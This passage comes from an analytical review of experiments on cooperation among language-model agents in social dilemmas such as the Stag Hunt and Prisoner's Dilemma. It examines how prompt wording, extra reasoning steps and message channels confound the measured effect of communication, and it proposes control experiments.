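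The whole treatment lowered payoffs by 58.1 tokens, but this total combines a 39.4-token gain from no lessons to neutral ones with a 97.5-token loss from neutral lessons to strategic ones. The agents seem to have carried only the lessons from one game to the next, so those with neutral lessons differed from the untrained ones mainly by a few bland sentences. Taken at face value, the results suggest that these sentences raised payoffs by 39 tokens.

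That gain may well be noise. In the separate communication experiment, the silent agents played what appears to be the same game with the same models and averaged 184.4 tokens, 27 fewer than the untrained agents here. Since two baselines that should match differ by that much, a gap of 39 tokens is weak evidence of a real effect, though a gap of 97.5 is harder to dismiss.

The paper also lists a cooperation rate of 0.0% with both kinds of lesson, but the payoffs are a safer guide. If all four players had kept everything, each would have finished with 200 tokens. An average of 251.1 requires average contributions of at least 8.5 of the 20 tokens per round, so the rate must use a stricter definition of cooperation than contributing some tokens.

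The equivalent test for messages would keep both communication prompts unchanged and let every agent write its word, but show all of them neutral words such as "considering" instead. If the agents still hunted stag, the content of the words could not be the reason.

A second test would isolate the wording by giving silent agents the talking agents' action prompt without the section that displays the messages. Some sentences would need changing, because an agent that has seen no messages can't say whether they are a trick. Asking "Do the other players intend to cooperate, or might they let you down?" instead would preserve most of the tone. The experimenter could also give talking agents the silent agents' sentence about the risk of coordination failure. Testing both wordings with and without messages would show how much the wording and the messages each contribute, and whether messages work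 only under the friendlier wording. Thirty three-round games with four silent agents take only 360 model calls.

### A warning that only the talking agents receive

In other studies, the extra wording discourages trust. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing how long it would last. (This is not the replay study they wrote with Zhu.) In the message condition, each agent sent one sentence before every move. The instructions said that messages were not binding and that agents should interpret their partner's statements cautiously. The silent agents acted on the history alone, so they had no reason to receive this warning.

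Lore and Heydari measured how stable cooperation was, not how much of it occurred. For each combination of model and setting, they calculated the average cooperation rate in each of the ten rounds, fitted a smooth curve through the ten points, and measured how far the points typically lay from the curve. A score of 0 means that the averages followed the curve exactly, and higher scores mean more erratic play. Agents that always defect are perfectly stable on this measure, so a warning that made agents defect consistently would count as a success for communication. If the study had measured the amount of cooperation, the warning would probably have made messages look less effective than they are. Lore and Heydari report no run without the warning and none in which silent agents received a similar one.

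The researchers varied the prompts and the decoding, which is how the program picks each word from the model's probabilities. They tested four models in six settings, such as business, teamwork and international relations, and ran 100 games for each of the 24 combinations. The table shows how many combinations changed significantly when the researchers added messages.

| Version of the experiment | More stable with messages | Less stable with messages |
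|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 17 | 0 |
| A few words changed | 15 | 0 |
| Heavier rewording | 12 | 1 |
| Original prompts, temperature zero | 11 | 2 |
| One-word messages | 13 | 0 |

Messages still have a stabilising effect when the prompts are reworded, but in fewer cases. They made IBM's Granite more stable in all six settings under all three sets of prompts. They made Falcon more stable in three settings under the original prompts, but in only one under the heavier rewording. Under that rewording, messages also made Google's Gemma less stable in the teamwork setting.

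These tests do not rule out the warning as a cause. Lore and Heydari say the heavier rewording preserved the conceptual content of the original instructions, so the warning presumably remained in every version of the message condition. Rewording both conditions shows that the result does not depend on particular phrases, but any difference in meaning between the conditions remains.

In the same data, rewording the prompts sometimes lowered instability even without messages. In the business setting, silent agents running on Qwen had an instability score of 0.41 under the original prompts and 0.13 under the heavier rewording. Adding messages to the original prompts lowered the score to below 0.01, so rewording alone achieved about 70% of the reduction that messages did. The proportion was similar in the environment setting but much lower in the neutral one, and Granite's score in the business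 setting hardly changed with the rewording.

At temperature zero, silent Qwen and Granite agents had the same score of 0.52 in 11 of their 12 combinations, roughly the score they would get if all of them switched between cooperating and defecting every round. Messages removed most or all of this instability. But the 100 games in each combination were nearly identical, so the counts in that row are not really significance tests.

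### How far wording moves play when nobody talks

Earlier work had already found framing effects in these games with older models. In 2024, Lorè and Heydari compared how much game structure and contextual framing influenced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. *Framing the Game* (2025) reports that the study found Llama 2 had a more nuanced grasp of the games but was still sensitive to context. It also criticises the design for using only five fixed contexts and for showing the models the payoff matrix, which signals that the task is a game.

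*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that, across three models and four games, presenting the interaction as sharing between friends instead of as business raised cooperation by 30.7 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it comes from reconstructed published rates instead of new runs, with a 30% reduction in sensitivity to keep it conservative.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence. The researchers had pairs of agents play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed payoffs and changed one part of the prompt at a time, running 30 games per condition. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

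| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

The persona is the part of the prompt that describes the agent's character or strategy. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version of its persona and 23.0% with a more descriptive version of the same persona. Each figure in the table is the largest of several gaps, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording.

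The second row is the closest comparison for the Stag Hunt prompts because it includes neutral, moralised and risk-focused versions of the game. Those framings changed cooperation by 3 to 19 points. The third row is also relevant, since adding messages changes the history that agents read. Effects of this size would not by themselves take a group from never cooperating to almost always cooperating. However, they come from a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a small influence could have a larger effect in the Stag Hunt because of its threshold.

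Ye and colleagues also found that a prompt can have a larger effect when models play each other. Switching GPT-5.2 between the plain and descriptive personas changed its cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four simple programmed opponents, but by 75.2 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini, but shrank by 8.8 points for DeepSeek. An experimenter who tests a new instruction on a single agent may therefore badly underestimate its effect in a group.

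Changing the story in a prompt does not change every model's behaviour. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game as a community project in which members made investments. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the four models in Madmoun and Lahlou's groups, contributed 93.5% of its tokens under the original wording and 94.0% under the new one. Its contributions were already near the maximum, so the new wording could have lowered them but not raised them much. The paper also describes the core behaviour of OpenAI's o1-mini as intact, although the share of free-riders fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. That drop could be due to chance, because there was only one run with the new wording.

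The prompts in a communication phase may also restate the payoffs as numbers. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), 14 models read realistic scenarios with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way. Adding explicit payoffs made the models 7.7 points more likely to choose the equilibrium action and 10.6 points less likely to choose what was best for everyone together. This addition changes more than the wording, because the payoffs also settle details that a story leaves open.

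The cleanest test of prompt wording changes only the units of the payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number preserves every comparison between them, so an agent that cares only about its score should play exactly as before. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000 on five models in five languages, running 10,000 ten-round games without messages. Cooperation changed substantially with the multiplier, often in opposite directions for different models. At the two smallest scales, where no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when their prompt included "You are selfish" than when it called them cooperative. At larger scales, this pattern reversed for Claude and Gemini.

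These results make the no-message condition a less reliable baseline than it appears. Its cooperation rate is specific to one model, one prompt wording and one scale. A different but equally reasonable prompt could have left much more or much less room for messages to increase cooperation.

### When the effect of talking depends on the language

Most of these studies change the wording without letting agents talk. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* varied both the wording and whether agents could exchange messages. It used FAIRGAME, a program that runs language models through games with configurable prompts, payoffs and personalities. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick played 4,320 Prisoner's Dilemma games in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, half of them with messages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts. Each agent had a cooperative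 or selfish personality and did not know its partner's. Each configuration ran ten times.

The effect of messages varied by model and language. With messages, Llama 4 Maverick's agents collected lower penalties, a sign of more cooperation, in Arabic and in most of the English experiments, but higher penalties in Vietnamese. The slight fall in GPT-4o's cooperation mentioned earlier appeared in all three languages. The paper's conclusion that communication fosters cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore fits only one of its two models, and only in two of the three languages. The paper charts these effects but does not report their sizes as numbers.

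The pattern for Llama changed again in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In Vietnamese, messages helped or made no difference, but in English and Arabic the agents often did slightly better without them. The confidence intervals were wide, partly because this game had only a third as many runs.

The language of a prompt can determine whether talking appears to help or hurt, even when the payoffs are identical. Translation changes the rules, the personality line, the request for a message and the messages themselves, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes matters. Llama's average penalty was also lower in Vietnamese than in the other two languages, which left less room for messages to reduce it.

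The Arabic results may have a simpler problem. Han and colleagues found that FAIRGAME's standard Arabic and Chinese templates for the silent Prisoner's Dilemma list the outcomes as penalties but then tell the agent to maximise its reward. An agent that took this literally would aim for the larger numbers. In the standard version, cooperating brings a penalty of 10 instead of 6 if the partner defects, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner cooperates, so this agent would always cooperate. The experimenters would then mistake its misreading of the instruction for goodwill.

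It is unclear whether the 2025 study used the same Arabic sentence. If it did, the error would presumably have affected both the silent and the talking agents, so it would not have directly created a difference between them. Messages could still have changed how often agents acted on the mistaken sentence, for instance if one agent's remarks about keeping penalties low alerted the other to the contradiction. Repeating the Arabic games with a corrected goal sentence, with and without messages, would show whether the error affected the comparison.

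## The extra reasoning step and the effect of writing a message

Even with identical wording, only the talking agent writes a message before it acts. Writing the message could change the agent's own choice even if nobody reads it. The agent gets another call in which to reason about the game. It may also see its stated intention when it chooses, and a statement such as "I will cooperate" may act as an anchor that makes it more likely to cooperate.

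The effects of extra reasoning and of writing a message overlap, because the reasoning can affect the action only if the program copies some of it into the next prompt. In Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt, apparently only an agent's one-word message is carried over. GovSim's agents also keep a written note, so more of their earlier reasoning can reach the next prompt.

### Whether more reasoning lowers cooperation

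Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a one-shot public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them all into a pot. The pot is doubled and split equally, so a contributor gets back half of their own contribution. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 runs. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%.

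The prompt didn't tell the model to maximise its own score. But in one run, the last of the model's five reasoning steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so the selfish goal came from the model's own reasoning.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

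| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The first three rows of the table compare different models, which may differ in more than how much they reason. The last row is the cleanest comparison because it shows a single model with extended thinking on and off. Cooperation barely fell when extended thinking was on, a much smaller effect than in the OpenAI and Google pairs.

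*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports a similar split. In its 15-round public goods game, seven agents who could not talk each received 20 tokens per round. The conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so the trend is suggestive at best, but it goes against the idea that more reasoning always makes a model more selfish.

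*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same games with and without a reasoning step. Agents played up to 500 rounds, were told that another round was very likely, and could see a limited number of past rounds. With 80 rounds visible, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first. Requiring reasoning lowered cooperation by as much as 77.2 and 64.7 percentage points in two other models.

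These figures come from the game with the largest gap for each model. Llama's cooperation must have collapsed in the Trust Game, because with reasoning and the same history length it still cooperated 100% of the time in the other three games. Liu and colleagues report that removing reasoning generally helped, but the effect in a typical game is much smaller than the figure for Llama.

Their explanation is that reasoning agents often list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. They tested the effect of reasoning style by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a small open model, on public goods game reasoning that emphasised long-term consequences. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, which it was not trained on. But 98% of the selected reasoning ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught the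 model to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

What a model reasons about may therefore matter more than how long it reasons. Asking an agent which word will convince others to coordinate directs its attention to the others and to the joint outcome, while asking it to analyse its options step by step may direct its attention to its own payoff. So the drop in cooperation that Li and Shirado found with general reasoning need not occur when an agent reasons about a message.

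The drop may also not occur in more recent models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in one-shot social dilemmas and found that the recent ones nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested both ways, defected either way. When the games were repeated, its average payoffs were also similar, at 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

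Only GPT-4o still cooperated in about half of its one-shot decisions, but in the public goods game it kept its points about 80% of the time. It contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game, where a contributed point also returned half a point to its owner. However, Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points and made it reason first. Those changes probably explain much of the gap, though the group size and total return also differed.

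Reasoning can also favour cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a harmony game, in which cooperating pays more whatever the partner does. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all used as reasoning models, cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not. In the main experiment, the reasoning models also tended to give more weight to their partner's strategy. The two groups are different models, so they differ in more than whether they reason, but both results fit the idea that reasoning helps a model find its best reply.

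In a Stag Hunt, the best choice depends on what the others will do, so an extra reasoning step could raise or lower cooperation. Recent models don't always reach the better outcome. In Tewolde and colleagues' Stag Hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly had trouble identifying and choosing stag.

### How the extra step distorts the measured effect of talk

If writing a message makes an agent reason more, and reasoning makes it less cooperative, then a comparison of talking and silent agents understates the benefit of the rest of the communication phase. Suppose silent agents cooperate 40% of the time, the extra reasoning lowers this by 15 percentage points, and everything else about communication raises it by 35. The experimenter would observe a gain of 20 points, when the other components had actually added 35. (These numbers are invented.)

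This could make messages look less helpful than they are, or even useless. But the size of the distortion depends on how much the silent agents already reason. Madmoun and Lahlou's silent agents wrote out their reasoning before acting. In Li and Shirado's experiment, most of the fall in cooperation had occurred by five or six reasoning steps, and adding more did not reverse it. A second round of reasoning may therefore change much less than the first.

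Extra reasoning can barely reduce cooperation in recent models that already defect in nearly every one-shot dilemma. If messages raise cooperation in these models, generic reasoning is an unlikely explanation, unless the request for a message has changed what they reason about.

Communication can also affect how much computation a model does, even when it adds no explicit reasoning. A model processes text in small units called tokens, and each token can draw on the computation done for those before it. Even meaningless filler could therefore let a model work more on a problem before it answers. Repeating the rules could also help, because the model can refer to the complete first copy while it processes the second.

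How much a message round repeats the rules or adds text depends on how the program builds its prompts. Madmoun and Lahlou's agents probably saw the rules only once when choosing, and four one-word messages add very little text. A continuing chat that restates the rules before every move would add both repetition and many tokens. Better computation would not necessarily increase cooperation, since in a one-shot dilemma it could make the advantage of defecting clearer.

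### Whether an agent's own words influence its next choice

Li and Shirado ran a test that is relevant to anchoring. After GPT-4o chose whether to contribute, they left its answer in the conversation and prompted it to reflect on the outcomes and answer again. Its likelihood of cooperating fell by 57.7%. If that likelihood started at the same 96%, it fell to about 41% for the second answer.

The model's earlier choice clearly didn't bind it. But an instruction to reflect encourages the model to reconsider, and may suggest that its first answer was wrong. An agent that has just told its partner "I will cooperate" gets no such hint, so its own words could still have more influence on what it does in an ordinary game with messages.

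When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 rounds visible to an agent in the Trust Game with invented mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. But the invented rounds changed both the agent's own past moves and its partner's, so the agent may have continued what looked like its own pattern, or it may have trusted a partner with a better record. The replay experiment by Lorè and colleagues comes closer to testing anchoring because some of its conditions vary the agent's own message.

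*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) kept private writing in every condition and added public comments in only some. The experiment measured information aggregation, which is how well a market combines what different traders know, rather than cooperation. Three agents traded on a question such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million, and each had part of the information needed to answer it. If they had all shared it honestly, they would have known the answer.

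In every market, the agents wrote a private justification for each trade, which could appear only in their own later prompts. Where comments were allowed, they also wrote comments for the other traders. In the first wave, which had 1,772 markets and eight models, allowing comments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Theory predicted this result, because fully rational traders could infer everything they needed from prices. In practice the markets had room to improve, since in the hardest version the median market gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.5, no better than chance. But the traders had conflicting interests, so they had reasons to withhold information that partners in a Stag Hunt would want to share.

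The experiment also supports the concern that a private-note control may change what a model writes as well as who reads it. In 99% of markets, the agents' public comments were shorter on average than their private justifications and differed from them in meaning.

### A conflict game in which silent agents also write messages

The no-message condition in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* comes closer to a private-note control than most. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends when either attacks or after ten periods, though the agents don't know about the ten-period limit. In both conditions, each agent returns an action, a message and some reasoning. In the no-message condition, the program doesn't deliver the messages, but it shows each agent its own earlier messages and reasoning.

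Both groups therefore write messages and can see their own words later. With communication, the share of games that ended in war fell from 65% to 42.5%, across 80 games in each condition. The timing of the wars is revealing:

| | No communication | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 80 | 80 |
| Wars that began in period 1 | 51 | 33 |
| Wars that began later | 1 | 1 |

The conditions differ by 18 games, or 22.5 percentage points, and the entire difference is present in period 1. Agents could not read any messages until period 2, so the content of received messages cannot explain it.

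The act of writing is an unlikely explanation too, because agents in both conditions wrote a message. The output format also lists the action before the message and the reasoning, so an agent that follows this order chooses its action before writing either, though a reasoning model may still have thought about the message beforehand. The remaining explanations are the wording that introduced the channel, the knowledge that the other agent could speak, and chance. The paper prints only the prompt for the version without communication, so readers cannot compare the wording. Chance is unlikely, because the estimated effect is almost four times its standard error.

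A flaw in the silent agents' prompt may have made the gap smaller. The agents were told to write a "message" but not that nobody would receive it. Some may have assumed that the other agent would read it, in which case the silent condition already included part of the effect of communication.

### Why reasoning logs are weak evidence of cause

Maxim Chupilkin, who ran the conflict game, also searched the agents' private reasoning for recurring phrases and classified each entry by its main line of argument. The share of entries mainly about trust or signalling rose from 5.1% without communication to 14.0% with it. He argues that communication shifted the agents from comparing one-off payoffs to maintaining a cooperative understanding.

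Peace could have produced this change in the logs, though. A game that lasts ten periods generates 20 reasoning entries, while one that ends in war in the first period generates only two. The 28 peaceful games without communication therefore account for about 560 of 666 entries, and the 46 peaceful games with communication for about 920 of 990. Most entries come from agents that have already avoided war, often for many periods, and so have an established pattern of trust to write about.

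The mix of models also changed. Claude Sonnet never went to war in either condition, so its 20 games supplied about 60% of the entries without communication but only 40% with it. Comparing first-period entries within each model would avoid both problems. Even then, agents with a public channel would have more reason to use words such as "signal", whether or not signalling affected their choice.

Chupilkin cautions that the logs are text generated under experimental instructions and do not reveal mental states with certainty. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts from agents that could help one another without any loss to themselves. Explicit reasoning in favour of defection appeared in 39.3% of those from OpenAI's o3, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers acknowledge that such reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of determining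 it, but they consider the consistency of the patterns informative. That is reasonable, although, as with messages, a single disposition could produce both the reasoning and the action.

Logs can also leave out something that affects behaviour. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) compared models' choices with the reasons they wrote. One model differed noticeably from the others in whether it gave preferred tasks to a counterparty associated with video games, but its reasoning didn't clearly attribute the choice to that association. For closed models, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which revealed even less of the variation in behaviour.

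Checking whether an agent's reasoning mentions the messages therefore doesn't show whether they had an effect.

### An experiment that would separate the two routes

The missing experiment needs a private note of the same length as the message, equal token budgets and an identical action prompt. One way to run it is with a one-shot game and two calls per decision. In the first call, the agent reasons and then states its intention in one sentence. In the second, it reads the rules again, together with a fixed amount of text under the heading "Your earlier notes", and chooses an action. The program varies only that text:

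| Text under "Your earlier notes" | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Dummy text | Baseline |
| The agent's reasoning, without its stated intention | First route |
| The stated intention, without the reasoning | Second route |
| Both | Any overlap between the two routes |

The program pads each version with dummy text to the same number of tokens. It also has to remove any conclusion from the reasoning, such as "so I should cooperate", or the second row would also contain an intention. Every agent makes both calls with the same limits, so none gets more room to reason. For reasoning models, the limit must cover the hidden reasoning as well as the visible text.

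The third row still wouldn't prove anchoring. An agent that writes "I will cooperate" was probably more inclined to cooperate anyway. To test whether the sentence itself matters, the program can assign each agent a stated intention at random from another run and present it as the agent's own. The anchoring effect is then

*P*(cooperate | assigned "I will cooperate") − *P*(cooperate | assigned "I will defect").

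A difference near zero would mean that agents ignore their stated intentions, while a large one would mean that writing a message can commit an agent even if no one receives it.

To compare private writing with communication, the experimenter would add a condition in which the first call describes the sentence as a message to the other player. The length limit and action prompt would stay the same, and the program would deliver the messages only after both players had acted. Any difference between the two conditions would then come from writing for an audience and expecting the other player to do the same.

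Detecting small effects requires about 1,200 decisions per condition. At that sample size, the four conditions in the table would require 9,600 calls for each model and game. The experiment should include both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt, because extra reasoning may affect cooperation differently in each.

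## Knowing that others can speak

When a program lets language models talk, each agent learns that the other players can speak, and this could change its choice before it reads any messages. It might treat the others as a team, expect them to coordinate, or consider what they are saying to each other. Researchers who study people faced the same problem long before language models existed, and approached it by letting people meet or talk without discussing the game.

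### Contact and content in human groups

In a 1977 experiment, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee put people in groups of eight and had each person make one private choice to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earned $2.50. Defecting earned $12 but fined every member of the group $1.50, including the defector. A lone defector took home $10.50, but if all eight defected, everyone earned nothing.

Some groups discussed the dilemma first, while others stayed silent or could discuss only an unrelated topic. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) reports cooperation rates of 72% for the groups that discussed the dilemma and 31% for the rest. The 31% combines the silent groups with those that discussed an unrelated topic, but small talk is unlikely to have helped much. If there were equally many groups of each kind and small talk had raised cooperation by 20 percentage points, their rates would have been 21% and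 41%, both still far below 72%.

Dawes, Shaklee and Talarowski report in *On Getting People to Cooperate When Facing a Social Dilemma* that groups whose members had to announce a non-binding intention cooperated no more than groups that discussed the problem but were forbidden to make such commitments. The researchers had expected discussion to increase cooperation by getting people to commit themselves.

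People had often raised moral arguments in these discussions, so Dawes and colleagues tested the effect of having an experimenter make the arguments instead. They used 20 groups whose members could not communicate. Half the groups heard a long statement about self-interest and group welfare, which described one choice as cooperative and the other as exploiting the group. The other half heard only the rules. Cooperation was 63% with the statement and 24% without it. A similar experiment with psychology students found a smaller difference, 68% against 54%.

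In the first of these experiments, the moral statement raised cooperation by 39 points even though the players could not communicate. This was almost as much as the 41-point difference between the groups in 1977. Differences in wording between talking and silent conditions could therefore have a large effect on cooperation. However, Dawes and colleagues also report that earlier moral appeals of one or two sentences had not worked.

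Contact can also affect people without words. In *The sound of silence in prisoner's dilemma and dictator games*, Bohnet and Frey (1999) had some pairs of students look at each other in silence before they decided. This raised cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma and giving in a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. Because the recipient cannot return the favour, Bohnet and Frey conclude that expecting something back is only part of the explanation.

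Language models can't see each other, but an experimenter can tell them who they are playing with. Seyedin and colleagues did this in groups that mixed several models and elected a manager who could punish free-riders. Replacing anonymous labels with names such as "Claude" and "Grok" made no difference. But the anonymous groups already cooperated 99% to 100% of the time, so the names could hardly have raised cooperation further.

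Researchers still disagree about why relevant discussion increases cooperation so much among people. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) argued that the commitments people make during discussion, and then honour, explain its effect better than a sense of group identity does. This explanation could still hold for the earlier experiment, even though it banned commitments, because people can commit themselves without making a formal promise. For example, someone who warns the others that they would have to live with having defected comes close to promising to cooperate.

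If commitments are what matter, opening a channel could even lower cooperation when people don't use it. In *The Sound of Silence*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2019) propose that people who stay silent when they could have made a promise will act as if licensed to be selfish, and their experiment found some support for this. They also cite earlier findings that free-form promises increase trust and cooperation while short, ready-made ones do not. On that evidence, the one-word channels in some language-model experiments might increase cooperation between people less than a conversation would.

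Meta-analyses by Balliet (2010) and by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2025) support the general finding that communication increases cooperation among people. Pavitt (2018) reviews how the opportunity to talk and the content of what people say interact with group identity, social norms and trust. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, still describe the exact mechanisms as largely unclear.

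### People who chat with GPT-5.2

*Playing Against the Machine* tested whether communication also works when one player is a language model. In the experiment, 234 people each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 35%.

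People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with GPT-5.2, in 84% when they had one three-minute chat before the first round, and in 85% when they had a two-minute chat before every round. Chatting before every round made almost no further difference, which suggests that the first chat had most of the effect.

GPT-5.2 behaved much the same in the first round whether or not it could chat, cooperating in at least 89% of games. Among the people playing with it, 50% to 65% cooperated in the first round when they could not chat, compared with 85% to 93% when they could chat every round, depending on which of the seven games they played. Differences in how the model played cannot explain this gap. People may have believed what the model wrote, thought the game through while typing, felt bound by their own promises or come to like a partner they had talked to. Separating these explanations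 would require a condition with off-topic chat, which the experiment did not have.

The results over time suggest that chat increased cooperation partly by giving people information. Without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. With chat, the rate stayed at around 80%. People without chat could learn over several games that GPT-5.2 nearly always starts by cooperating, while people with chat could ask about its plans straight away. Even so, a gap of about 30 percentage points remained in the last three games.

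A fourth group played against other people and could chat before every round. Their chats had a median length of two words, and only 3% of their statements set out a rule for playing the game, which was nearly always to cooperate unconditionally. Both players still cooperated in 69% of rounds. 45% of the statements included a commitment to cooperate, so a brief promise may be enough without a detailed agreement.

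The people who played GPT-5.2 with chat were at a laboratory in Lancaster, while those who played it without chat were in Birmingham. The researchers do not expect the location to have mattered, and it seems unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

### Message limits that agents did or did not know about

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports the closest test of how language-model agents interpret the channel itself. It used the four-player Stag Hunt with one-word messages that Lahlou had earlier studied with Madmoun, and kept the same payoffs. With those payoffs, hunting stag was the better choice only if the chance that all three other players would do so was above 30%. The main group was Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.

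The researchers varied whose words each agent could see. In the broadcast version, everyone saw every word. In the ring version, each agent saw only the words of its two neighbours. In the star version, one agent, the hub, saw all the words, and the other three saw only the hub's. The researchers ran each version once with prompts that described these limits and once with prompts that did not. Every condition had 20 games of five rounds.

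The table gives the group cooperation rate, which is the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag, followed by the individual rate in brackets.

| Whose words an agent sees | Limits disclosed | Limits not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's (broadcast) | 70% (82%) | 100% (100%) |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% (35%) | 100% (100%) |
| Only the hub's, except for the hub itself (star) | 0% (24%) | 80% (88%) |

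In the ring, agents that did not know about the limits hunted stag every time. When they learned from the prompt that some messages were hidden, the whole group hunted stag in only 5 of 100 rounds. El Mir and colleagues argue that missing information cannot have caused the drop, because the agents were missing a player's message in both cases. They suggest that an agent that knows about hidden messages starts to reason about players whose intentions it cannot see. They present this explanation as established in the abstract but call it a conjecture in the body of the paper.

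All 720 of the study's games, including repetitions with two other sets of models, had a communication phase, so the study can't show whether a limited channel is better or worse than none. It does show that agents can write messages, read some of the replies and still almost never coordinate.

### What else differed between the prompts

The disclosed and undisclosed prompts differed in more than whether they mentioned the limits:

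- The disclosed prompts also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said, and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?"
- The undisclosed prompts left out the number of players, referring to "a group of players" instead of four.
- The undisclosed prompts also removed the past words and actions of any player whose messages the agent could not see.

The shortened history cannot explain the perfect score in the ring. No player there ever hunted hare, so the history omitted only cooperative actions.

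The number of players is harder to rule out as a confound. The study's ordinary baseline helps because its prompt specifies four players and shows every word, but doesn't mention visibility. It differs from the disclosed broadcast version mainly in lacking the text about visibility and safety, and from the undisclosed version mainly in stating the number of players.

| Broadcast version | Number of players stated | Text about visibility and safety | Group cooperation rate |
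|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| Baseline | Yes | No | 77% |
| Undisclosed | No | No | 100% |

When every word was visible, the text about visibility lowered cooperation by 7 points, well within the margins of error of 13 to 15 points. Leaving out the number of players raised cooperation by 23 points. So most of the 30-point gap between the disclosed and undisclosed broadcast versions seems to come from leaving out the number of players rather than from the disclosure.

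One possible reason is that an agent can use the number of players to work out its risk. If it knows that there are three others, it can calculate that each must be more than about 67% likely to hunt stag for hunting stag to be worthwhile. It cannot do this if it reads only that "all players" must hunt stag.

The missing player count could matter even more in the ring. An agent that sees its neighbours' words but isn't told how many players there are may conclude that it has heard from everyone. It would then have no unseen players to worry about, as El Mir and colleagues suggest, but it would hunt stag because it was wrong about the size of the group. The researchers had a good reason to leave the count out, since an agent that knew there were four players might have noticed that a word was missing, but they could have left it out of the disclosed prompts too.

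The question about safety may also be a cause, because it directs the agent's reasoning towards the risk of hunting stag. According to the paper's appendix, the disclosed prompts for all three versions contained this question. If so, it did little harm when every word was visible. But an instruction to consider unseen players has little to refer to when every word is visible, so it might only have an effect when some words are hidden.

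Two more ring conditions would help separate these explanations. One would disclose the limits without giving the number of players, and the other would disclose them without asking about safety. If cooperation stayed near 5% in both, El Mir and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

### Whether the agents' doubts were reasonable

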